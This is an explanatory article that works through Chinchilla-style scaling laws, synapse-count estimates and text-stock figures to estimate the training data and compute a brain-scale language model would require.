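# Training data for a brain-scale model: what compute-optimal scaling would demand and what exists

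## Parameters, tokens and the question of data at brain scale

A brain-scale model is a neural network with about as many parameters as a human brain has synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The usual estimates range from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses per brain, so the model would have roughly 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion parameters.

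Developers train language models on text, which software first cuts into short pieces called tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a fixed amount of computing gives the best model when developers supply about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Put the two numbers together:

10^15 parameters × 20 tokens per parameter = 2 × 10^16 tokens

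*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the effective stock of public human-written text at about 3 × 10^14 tokens. The effective stock excludes poor text and counts the rest a few times over, since a model can usefully train on the same text more than once. The brain-scale model would need about 67 times that stock.

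### Why anyone would fix the size first

The people who calculate training data from the size of the brain are mostly forecasters. Nobody knows how large a network must be to do everything a person can do, but the brain does all of it, and its size can be measured at least roughly. A company with a fixed amount of computing would choose the size of its model and the amount of text together, and would have no reason to aim at the size of a brain.

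The best-known forecast of this kind is Bio Anchors, from Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It estimates when transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, might arrive. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, put its question in lay terms: what would it cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when will somebody be able to pay for it? In the versions Cotra trusts most, she first estimates how much computation the brain performs, then how many parameters a network doing a similar amount would have. Her central value is about 3 × 10^14 parameters, a little under the brain's synapse count. She then calculates the data requirement from the parameter count, using a formula that relates the two.

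Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists other anchors. One counts the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, and another counts what a single brain performs up to the age of 32. A third sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, which gives a far smaller network.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, calls the forecast's timeline, centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible, and attributes most of the error to algorithms improving much faster than Cotra assumed. It finds the anchors themselves a decent match to progress so far, though it allows that this could be luck. These findings concern computing power, and Karnofsky lists the assumption that computing power is the bottleneck among the ways Bio Anchors could be too optimistic. He argues that training also takes a huge number of attempts at the task,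 which for a language model are tokens of text, and that these may be prohibitively hard to arrange.

### What the words mean

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with its own parameters. A large parameter passes a signal on strongly, and a parameter near zero almost blocks it. The comparison with synapses is loose and rests only on the fact that they also pass signals on more or less strongly.

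Training starts from random parameters. The network makes a prediction for an example, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous and very mixed body of text. Developers then train the model further, for example to make it a helpful assistant, but the figure of 20 tokens per parameter refers to pretraining.

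A token is typically a piece of a word. In English, 1,000 tokens make about 800 words on average. The exact count depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) ran the tokenizers of five language models over the same collection of about a million scanned books from Harvard Library. The totals ranged from 248 billion to 311 billion tokens, the highest about a quarter above the lowest.

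Loss is the score that pretraining is designed to lower. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. An average loss of 2 over a lot of text means that the model typically gave the correct token a chance of about one in seven. Models are judged by their loss on text they have not seen, since a model could get a low loss on its training text by memorising it. Hoffmann and colleagues could use the loss recorded during training as a stand-in only because their collection held more text than any of their training runs used, so the text at each step was still new to the model.

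An epoch is one full pass of training over a dataset. A model trained for four epochs on a dataset of one trillion tokens has trained on four trillion tokens, and D stands for this second number. Villalobos and colleagues warn against confusing D with the size of the dataset. The difference matters once new text runs short, because developers can still raise D by repeating data but may not be able to enlarge the dataset.

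A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total number of FLOPs in a training run, C, measures how much computing the run took.

### What a training run costs

Researchers estimate C with a short formula, in which N is the number of parameters:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from counting multiplications and additions. A single layer with four inputs and three outputs has 12 parameters, because every input connects to every output. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes about 24 FLOP for the layer, or two per parameter.

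The backward pass then traces the error in the guess back through the network. At each layer, it calculates how the layer's parameters should change and how its inputs should have been different. The second result is used to adjust the layer before, which produced those inputs. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite data, explains that each of these two calculations is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one, so each takes another two FLOP per parameter. The total is six FLOP per parameter, two forward and four backward, or 72 FLOP for the little layer of 12 parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reaches the same figure by multiplying the two operations of the forward pass by three.

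The formula is an approximation. It leaves out some computation, including the attention operation, which relates each token to the others in the text. The GPT-3 paper puts attention at usually under 10 percent of the total for the models it covers. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, reports that the true constant tends to fall between 5 and 8. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, N has to mean the active parameters, as it does in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

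Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings, makes a good worked case. It has 70 billion parameters and they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is exactly 20 tokens per parameter:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla was designed to use the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters but far less training text. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives Gopher's budget as 5.76 × 10^23 floating-point operations, and the formula's estimate for Chinchilla is within about two percent of that. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter caught on because Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher.

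If D is always 20 times N, the formula becomes C ≈ 120 × N². A model ten times larger then needs ten times the text and a hundred times the computing.

The largest training sets that *ÜberWeb* lists for recent open models are those of the Qwen3 family, at 36 trillion tokens. The brain-scale model would need about 550 times as many.

### How much text that is

Volumes in the Harvard collection average about 230,000 to 290,000 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. At 250,000 tokens per volume, 2 × 10^16 tokens would fill 80 billion volumes.

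There are nowhere near that many books. Taycher (2010), in *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*, reported that Google had counted 129,864,880 different books in the world, with each edition of a work counted separately. Together, these would contain about 3 × 10^13 tokens. The brain-scale model would need more than 600 times as many different books.

Neither figure is very reliable. Weinberger (2010), in *How many books*, pointed out that any such count depends on an arbitrary definition of a book, and the Harvard volumes date mostly from 1820 to 1920 and may be longer or shorter than books in general. Even if the world has twice as many books as Google counted and they are twice as long as estimated, the model would need about 150 libraries. If both figures are instead half the original estimates, it would need about 2,500.

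### Which errors matter

Most of the numbers in this subject are uncertain by a factor of about two, but this mostly doesn't matter because the quantities differ by powers of ten. The exponent in 10^15 is the number of zeros after the 1, so adding one to it multiplies the number by ten, which researchers call an order of magnitude. A shortfall of 67 times is a little under two orders of magnitude.

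If the model needed 10 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the shortfall would drop from a factor of 67 to 33. Doubling the stock as well would bring it down to 17. Eliminating the shortfall would take about six such twofold corrections, all in the same direction, so a tokenizer that produces a quarter more tokens makes no meaningful difference. A model a hundred times smaller, with 10^13 parameters, would need 2 × 10^14 tokens, which the existing stock would cover.

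Only three numbers go into the shortfall: the parameter count, the tokens required for each parameter, and the stock. Multiply the first two and divide by the third. Two of the three have published ranges wide enough to matter. The parameter count could be 10^14 or 10^15, depending on the estimate of synapses, and Villalobos and colleagues give a 90 percent interval for the stock that runs from 10^14 to 10^15 tokens. With the ratio held at 20, the requirement comes to these multiples of the stock:

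| Parameters | Stock of 10^14 tokens | Stock of 3 × 10^14 | Stock of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 20 times | 7 times | 2 times |
| 10^15 | 200 times | 67 times | 20 times |

The stock falls short in every cell, but the size of the shortfall differs greatly between the corners. A developer who is short by a factor of two might get by with some extra sources and slightly more efficient use of data, while one who is short by a factor of 200 needs either a different kind of data or a different way of training.

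The table holds the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and this assumption depends most on extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their result from models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and a brain-scale model, with 10^15 parameters, would be some 60,000 times larger. Their projections stop at a model of 10 trillion parameters, a hundredth of the size of a brain-scale model, for which they give 216 trillion tokens, already most of the effective stock. They warn of significant uncertainty when extrapolating over many orders of magnitude.

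## How scaling laws set the number of tokens per parameter

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers fit the formula to the losses of many small models, then use it to plan a large run that is too expensive to repeat. They derive the ratio by finding the model size and amount of text that the formula predicts will give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. The result depends on four of the formula's five constants, and researchers' estimates of those four differ considerably.

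### The loss formula

Hoffmann and colleagues used this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model with unlimited text, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, which cannot represent every pattern in language. B/D^β is the penalty for limited text. Both penalties shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and the exponents α and β set how fast. With α at 0.35, doubling the model's size removes about a fifth of the size penalty, and a tenfold increase removes a little over half. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula treats every token as new text, and they add a term for repetition.

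The best published constants for the Hoffmann experiments come from a later re-analysis. In it, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These are enough to work out what the formula predicts for Gopher and Chinchilla, which used about the same amount of computing:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
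| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Size penalty | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Data penalty | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by nearly 0.06. The difference in total loss looks tiny because the floor makes up most of both totals. Chinchilla's loss above the floor, which is the part a developer can reduce, is 14 percent smaller than Gopher's.

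### Finding the best split

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing, C. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing the size of the model also settles the number of tokens:

D = C/(6N)

Substituting this into the loss formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

Now make the model one percent larger. The developer can then afford one percent fewer tokens. The size penalty falls by about α percent of itself (0.35 percent, with the constants above) and the data penalty rises by about β percent of itself. Enlarging the model pays for as long as the fall is greater than the rise. At the best size the two cancel out:

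α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Setting the derivative of L to zero gives the same condition. When α and β are equal, the condition makes the two penalties equal. Chinchilla's penalties, 0.0815 and 0.0752, are close to equal.

Replacing D with C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives the closed form that Hoffmann and colleagues print:

N = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β)

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, where b = α/(α + β)

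G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

The exponents a and b always add up to one, because N times D has to equal C/6. If α and β are the same, both a and b are one half, so a hundred times more computing should buy a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. The ratio of tokens to parameters then stays where it was. In general it is:

D/N = (1/G²) × (C/6)^(b − a)

The ratio of tokens to parameters rises with scale if α is larger than β and falls if β is larger. When α is larger, the size penalty shrinks faster than the data penalty, so more of each increase in computing has to go to text. The ratio stays nearly constant only if the exponents are nearly equal. Its level, such as 20 or 60 tokens per parameter, depends mostly on A and B.

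The level of the best ratio is hard to measure because the loss barely changes near the minimum. With the constants above, training a model half Chinchilla's size on twice the text, at 80 tokens per parameter, uses the same compute and raises the predicted loss by only 0.005. About a fifth more compute would make up the difference. A developer can therefore miss the best ratio by a wide margin with little effect on the loss. Small errors in measured losses can also greatly change a researcher's estimate of the ratio.

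### Three estimates and one test

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between parameters and tokens.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of computing. The first compared training curves from four runs of each model size, the longest sixteen times the length of the shortest, and found which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of computing. The second trained models of many different sizes at each of nine fixed amounts of computing between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Plotted by size, the losses for each amount form a valley, with models that are too small on the left and models trained on too little text on the right. The lowest point of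 a parabola fitted to each valley gave the best size. The third method fitted the loss formula to all the runs at once.

The exponent a, which describes how the best model size grows with computing, was 0.50 from the training curves, 0.49 from the fixed budgets and 0.46 from the formula. Because all three are close to one half, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the text should double whenever the model doubles. They repeated the fixed-budget analysis on a web dataset and on computer code, and again found that the model and the text should grow at roughly the same rate.

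The methods agreed less well on the best model size for a given budget. For Gopher's budget, they gave about 67 billion, 63 billion and 40 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at 70 billion, close to the largest estimate, partly because a larger model would need less text for the same amount of computing. A model with 40 billion parameters could have trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens with that computing, or 60 per parameter. The familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter therefore partly reflects a practical choice.

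Chinchilla did much better than Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, it averaged 65.1 percent against 54.4 and did worse on only four. It also had a lower loss on every part of a standard text collection, but Hoffmann and colleagues give this less weight because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages. The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher, at about one token per parameter, had far too little text. It can't show whether 20 tokens per parameter is better than 40, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained only one model at the new ratio.

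### Why the earlier law gave a much lower ratio

Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had reached a very different conclusion: "Big models may be more important than big data." In their law, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is the amount of computing used in training. With a hundred times more computing, a developer should train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text, so the number of tokens per parameter falls as models grow.

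Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, Gopher on 1.1, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, on about 0.5.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate explained why their results differed so much from those of Kaplan and colleagues for the same kind of model. The learning rate sets how large an adjustment the training procedure makes at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than a run planned to end at that point would have given, which made training on little text look less effective than it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a related explanation,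 that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early stages of training.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, put the idea to the test with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the old result and then changed one thing at a time. Their starting point was the exponent of 0.88 in Kaplan's data before the correction that brought it down to 0.73. On a web dataset called RefinedWeb, they obtained these values:

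| Setup (each row keeps the changes above it, except where noted) | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter across the budgets tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the computing in the last layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, without lowering the learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

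The learning-rate schedule accounts for very little of the change. The last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for every possible token, accounts for much more. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute count, although it makes up most of the total in the smallest models. Their warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, also lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so small models needed extra text just to complete it. Both problems raised the apparent need for text in small models only, so a line fitted to the results made large models appear to need relatively little.

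Pearce and Song (2024) offer a simpler account in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. This table is a negligible part of a large model, but in a model with about ten million other parameters it is as large as the rest combined. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training results for models of Kaplan's sizes. When they left out the embeddings and fitted a new law, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

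The two accounts weight the causes differently, but both trace most of the disagreement to bookkeeping and training choices that distort results for small models, and both support near-equal growth in parameters and tokens once those choices are corrected for. Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. They had noticed that their laws would contradict each other at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, and they expected the laws to fail at or before that point.

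### The error in the original formula fit

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants from the formula method, one of their three methods, imply about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, tried to find out why. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the results of 245 training runs from the position and colour of the points on a chart in the Chinchilla paper. Then they refitted the formula without five runs that had extremely little text per parameter.

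Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the paper by Hoffmann's team. The paper gives the data exponent β as 0.28, but comments left in its source file give 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens this rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent. More seriously, the program that searches for the best constants stopped too early. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining errors look small enough for the program to stop. The lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why Hoffmann's team reported such a narrow range for the exponent a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs.

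The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Including the five extreme runs raises the ratio to 25.6. The corrected fit supports the rule of thumb, but for budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Other forecasts had relied on the faulty constants. One was Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which uses the Chinchilla law to estimate when AI could automate science. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes how the corrected law brings the estimated date forward.

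### Other data and other fits

Researchers who fit scaling laws to their own data often get a different ratio. For Llama 3, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with compute budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, and found that the best number of tokens grows as C^0.53, where C is the compute budget. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) extends this trend to Meta's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and finds that the best split is 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the usual figure.

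Much of the gap between 20 and 41 tokens per parameter comes from extrapolating beyond the range of compute that Meta tested. Tokens grow with compute as C^0.53 and parameters as C^0.47, so the ratio grows as C^0.06. The ratio would have been roughly 25 at the top of the tested range, working back from Meta's large model.

Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text. This fits the formula. If the model learns more from each token, the data penalty is smaller and B goes down. With the corrected constants, lowering B by a tenth lowers the ratio by about a quarter. Quality can't fully explain why the ratios differ, though, because Meta filtered its text heavily and still found a high ratio. Tokens also vary in length, so the same number of tokens can hold quite different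 amounts of text. Llama 3's tokenizer fits 3.94 characters of English into each token, and Llama 2's fits 3.17.

Researchers have recently looked more closely at how scaling laws are fitted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the Chinchilla guidance holds up when the analysis is perturbed. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) is less reassuring. It studies scaling laws in terms of the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. It also cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in fitting parabolas to fixed-budget results, a method that both Hoffmann and Meta used.

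The form of the equation may also be wrong. In the Chinchilla formula, the size penalty is the same however much text the model has read. In Kaplan's formula, the effects of model size and amount of text depend on each other, and *Skaling* (2026) combines this feature with Chinchilla's exponents. When fitted to one large collection of training runs, the Chinchilla and *Skaling* formulas had similar errors in predicting runs far outside the fitted range (2.46 and 2.32). When fitted to only a limited selection of those runs, their errors were 9.82 and 1.57. A formula can therefore fit the known runs well and still predict poorly far outside their range, and a brain-scale model lies much further out than any of these tests.

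### Overtraining

All these ratios aim for the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training computation. They leave out the cost of running the model afterwards, and a small model costs less to run. Many developers therefore overtrain, meaning that they use more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives the example of the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, about 200 billion tokens would have been compute-optimal for a model of that size.

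With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the loss formula predicts that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens will reach about the same loss as a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 650 billion tokens. The small model takes more than five times as much computation to train, but less than a quarter as much per token to run. If running a model takes two FLOP per parameter for each token, the small model uses less computation overall after about 11 trillion tokens of use, which a popular service could reach.

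The numbers are only illustrative, since Meta's text and tokenizer differ from Hoffmann's. Still, a developer who expected heavy use of a brain-scale model would want more text than the compute-optimal amount, if more were available.

### Sparse models

The fits above all describe dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, splits many of its layers into separate blocks called experts. A small part of the network, the router, picks a few experts for each token and leaves the others idle. The cost of training depends only on the active parameters, but the model can still store what it learns in all its parameters, so "tokens per parameter" can mean two very different things. Three open models released between December 2024 and July 2025 show how different. The sizes and token counts are those in the developers' technical reports:

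| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,600 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 15 |

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about as much text as Chinchilla recommends for its total parameter count, but twenty times the amount recommended for its active parameter count. Neither column gives the compute-optimal ratio for a sparse model, because developers choose token counts based partly on running costs and the available text.

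Experiments on dense models can't show whether the rule should count total or active parameters, because the two are the same in a dense model. Sparse models may need more than 20 tokens per active parameter, because if the router picks an expert for only one token in 32, that expert learns from only a thirty-second of the text. Early research on sparse models is of little help. Hoffmann and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which the advantage of sparse models shrank as the models grew, but they note that it trained every model on the same number of tokens and may have underestimated the benefit of sparsity.

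For a brain-scale model with 10^15 total parameters, one in 32 of them active, the number of tokens needed depends heavily on whether we count active or total parameters. Twenty tokens per active parameter would come to about 6 × 10^14 tokens, twice the estimated stock of human text, while twenty per total parameter would come to 2 × 10^16. Synapses correspond most naturally to total parameters, since a synapse still exists when it is not passing on a signal, but we can't infer from this how much text a sparse model needs.

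### The ratio at 10^15 parameters

A brain-scale model would be nearly five powers of ten larger than the largest models in Hoffmann's and Meta's fits. In training computation the gap is about ten powers of ten. Over such a distance, a small difference between α and β turns into a large difference in the ratio. To see this, it helps to write the condition for the best split in terms of N alone:

D/N = (βB/αA)^(1/β) × N^(α/β − 1)

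The table below applies this to the two versions of the Chinchilla formula and extends the other published trends in the same way:

| Fit | Tokens per parameter at 70 billion parameters | At 10^15 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.003 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (corrected Chinchilla formula) | 18 | 11.5 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 22 | 22 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 33 | 110 |
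| Hoffmann and colleagues, original formula | 66 | 400 |

The first and last rows deserve little weight because researchers have found what went wrong in both cases, and Kaplan and colleagues did not expect their law to hold at this size. The remaining fits range from about 11 to 110 tokens per parameter, a factor of ten, although they agree within a factor of two at the size of Chinchilla.

Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, β is slightly larger than α, so the ratio falls as models grow. But the two differ by only 0.018 and each has a standard error of about 0.02, so the data are also compatible with a rising ratio. The Llama 3 figure is uncertain too. It starts from the split between parameters and tokens that Meta states for its large model, but the constants of Meta's fitted line, which it publishes rounded to two decimal places, give about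 45 tokens per parameter at 10^15 parameters.

Hoffmann's fixed-budget method has the same problem. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate its exponent a at 0.462 to 0.534 (10th to 90th percentile). Extrapolating from the method's best split at Gopher's compute budget to 10^15 parameters gives about 110 tokens per parameter at the low end of that range and about 6.5 at the high end.

Meta used small models to forecast how the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained with four orders of magnitude more computation, would do on a set of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. This is good evidence that loss falls predictably with scale, but much weaker evidence about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Meta could have checked the ratio only by training several models of different sizes with the same enormous budget. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that the valleys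 in the fixed-budget charts become flatter as the budget grows, so the bottom would be even harder to find in a larger experiment.

All the extrapolations in the table also assume a power law, which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their results, with the best model size growing more slowly at larger budgets. If the bend continues, the best model for a given budget is smaller than the straight line predicts, and a model of 10^15 parameters would need more tokens per parameter than the roughly 22 they projected.

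## The token and compute requirement at brain scale

The number of parameters affects the token and compute requirements more than the ratio of tokens to parameters does. Published figures for the brain range from about 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion parameters. At a fixed ratio, tokens grow in proportion to parameters and compute grows with their square, so this range implies a hundredfold difference in tokens and a ten-thousandfold difference in compute.

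### How many synapses a brain has

Carlsmith (2020) collected published estimates of synapse numbers in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Most put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith quotes the same range from a neuroscience textbook by Kandel and colleagues. The research group AI Impacts gives a narrower range of 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar uses 2.4 × 10^14.

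Researchers know the number of neurons to within about ten percent, but synapses are much harder to count. They are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they are visible only under an electron microscope, and they begin to decay soon after death.

The 10^15 figure is therefore the top of the range, not a best guess. The narrower estimates centre on about 2.5 × 10^14, and a model of that size would need a quarter as much text and a sixteenth as much computation.

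### Why a synapse is not a parameter

Neuroscientists often describe a synapse with one number, its weight, which is how much a signal arriving at the synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. In the simplest model Carlsmith considers, each signal adds the synapse's weight to a running total in the receiving neuron, which fires once the total is high enough. A neural network's parameters feed into sums in much the same way.

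Synapses and parameters differ in precision. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, enough for about 65,000 values. Carlsmith cites work by Bartol and colleagues that estimates a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, equivalent to about 26 distinguishable strengths, and other work in which some synapses have only two strengths. If only storage mattered, 10^15 synapses of 4.7 bits would be equivalent to about 3 × 10^14 parameters of 16 bits.

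But a synapse also holds information in its position. In a standard neural network layer, every input connects to every output, so the pattern of connections holds no information about what the network has learned. Brains grow new synapses and lose old ones, so what a person has learned lies partly in which neurons are connected. Singling out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, several times more than recording the strength of the connection. That figure is too high, since most neurons can reach only a small fraction of the others, but counting bits could still raise the brain's parameter count as easily as lower it.

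Synapses also change while the brain is in use, some within moments and some over much longer periods, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Synapses are unreliable too, and the chance that a given release site passes on an arriving signal can range from below 10 percent to above 90 percent.

Nobody has a conversion from synapses to parameters that accounts for all this. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and one of his clearest conclusions was that scientists understand very little about how the brain processes information. One parameter per synapse is a convention, and the true number could be several times higher or lower.

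### A lower count

A much lower estimate, 10 trillion to 30 trillion "effective" parameters, starts from how neurons are distributed across the brain. About 70 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Nearly all of those are tiny granule cells with around five connections each, so together they account for only about 350 billion synapses. The cerebellum also has some 15 million Purkinje cells, which are much larger and have 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each, adding at most 1.5 trillion. So although the cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons, it accounts for only roughly one trillion parameters.

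That leaves the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, with about 16 billion neurons. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, it has 16 trillion parameters. The rest of the brain has far fewer neurons, so the total stays between 10 trillion and 30 trillion.

The argument about the cerebellum is sound, and it shows why multiplying all 86 billion neurons by one average can mislead. The figure of 1,000 synapses per cortical neuron is harder to defend. It is the bottom of the usual range, chosen because many cortical neurons are smaller than the pyramidal cells behind the higher figures. But a common estimate for the cortex alone is 1.5 × 10^14 synapses, or more than 9,000 per neuron, which puts the total back above 10^14.

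A comparison with language models also supports the low estimate. The brain's main language areas take up perhaps 6 percent of the cortex and contain an estimated 400 million to 700 million neurons. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, that makes 400 billion to 700 billion parameters, about the size of the largest language models of 2022, which were in some ways as good with language as people.

The same reasoning fails for hearing. It gives the auditory cortex 700 billion to a trillion parameters, but OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper transcribes speech nearly as well as people do with little more than a billion. The auditory cortex does more than transcribe speech, but the language areas probably also do more than predict words. A match in one area is weak evidence when the estimate for another is off by a factor of several hundred, so about 2 × 10^13 is better treated as a lower limit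 than as an alternative best guess.

### What each size would need

The table applies 20 tokens per parameter to four sizes, and the formula C ≈ 6ND to the result. At 10^15 parameters, for example:

6 × 10^15 × (2 × 10^16) = 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP

The largest published estimate for a training run so far is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Epoch AI's figure for recent growth in the compute available for training, which is a factor of 3.6 a year. The last column shows how many years of growth at that rate it would take to get from that run to the compute needed for each size.

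| Parameters | Basis | Tokens | FLOP | Multiple of the largest run | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 | Low count from neurons | 4 × 10^14 | 4.8 × 10^28 | 96 | 3.6 |
| 10^14 | Bottom of the synapse range | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 2,400 | 6.1 |
| 2.5 × 10^14 | Middle of the narrower estimates | 5 × 10^15 | 7.5 × 10^30 | 15,000 | 7.5 |
| 10^15 | Top of the synapse range | 2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 240,000 | 9.7 |

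The smallest of these models needs a third more tokens than the estimated stock of human text, which is 3 × 10^14 tokens, and the others need far more.

The choice of ratio matters less for computation than for text. At 10^15 parameters, the more credible scaling fits give 11 to 110 tokens per parameter, or 1.1 × 10^16 to 1.1 × 10^17 tokens. The high end would add less than a year and a half to the last row of the table, because computation has been growing fast. It would also require more than five times as much text, and a developer can't make up for missing text by buying more chips.

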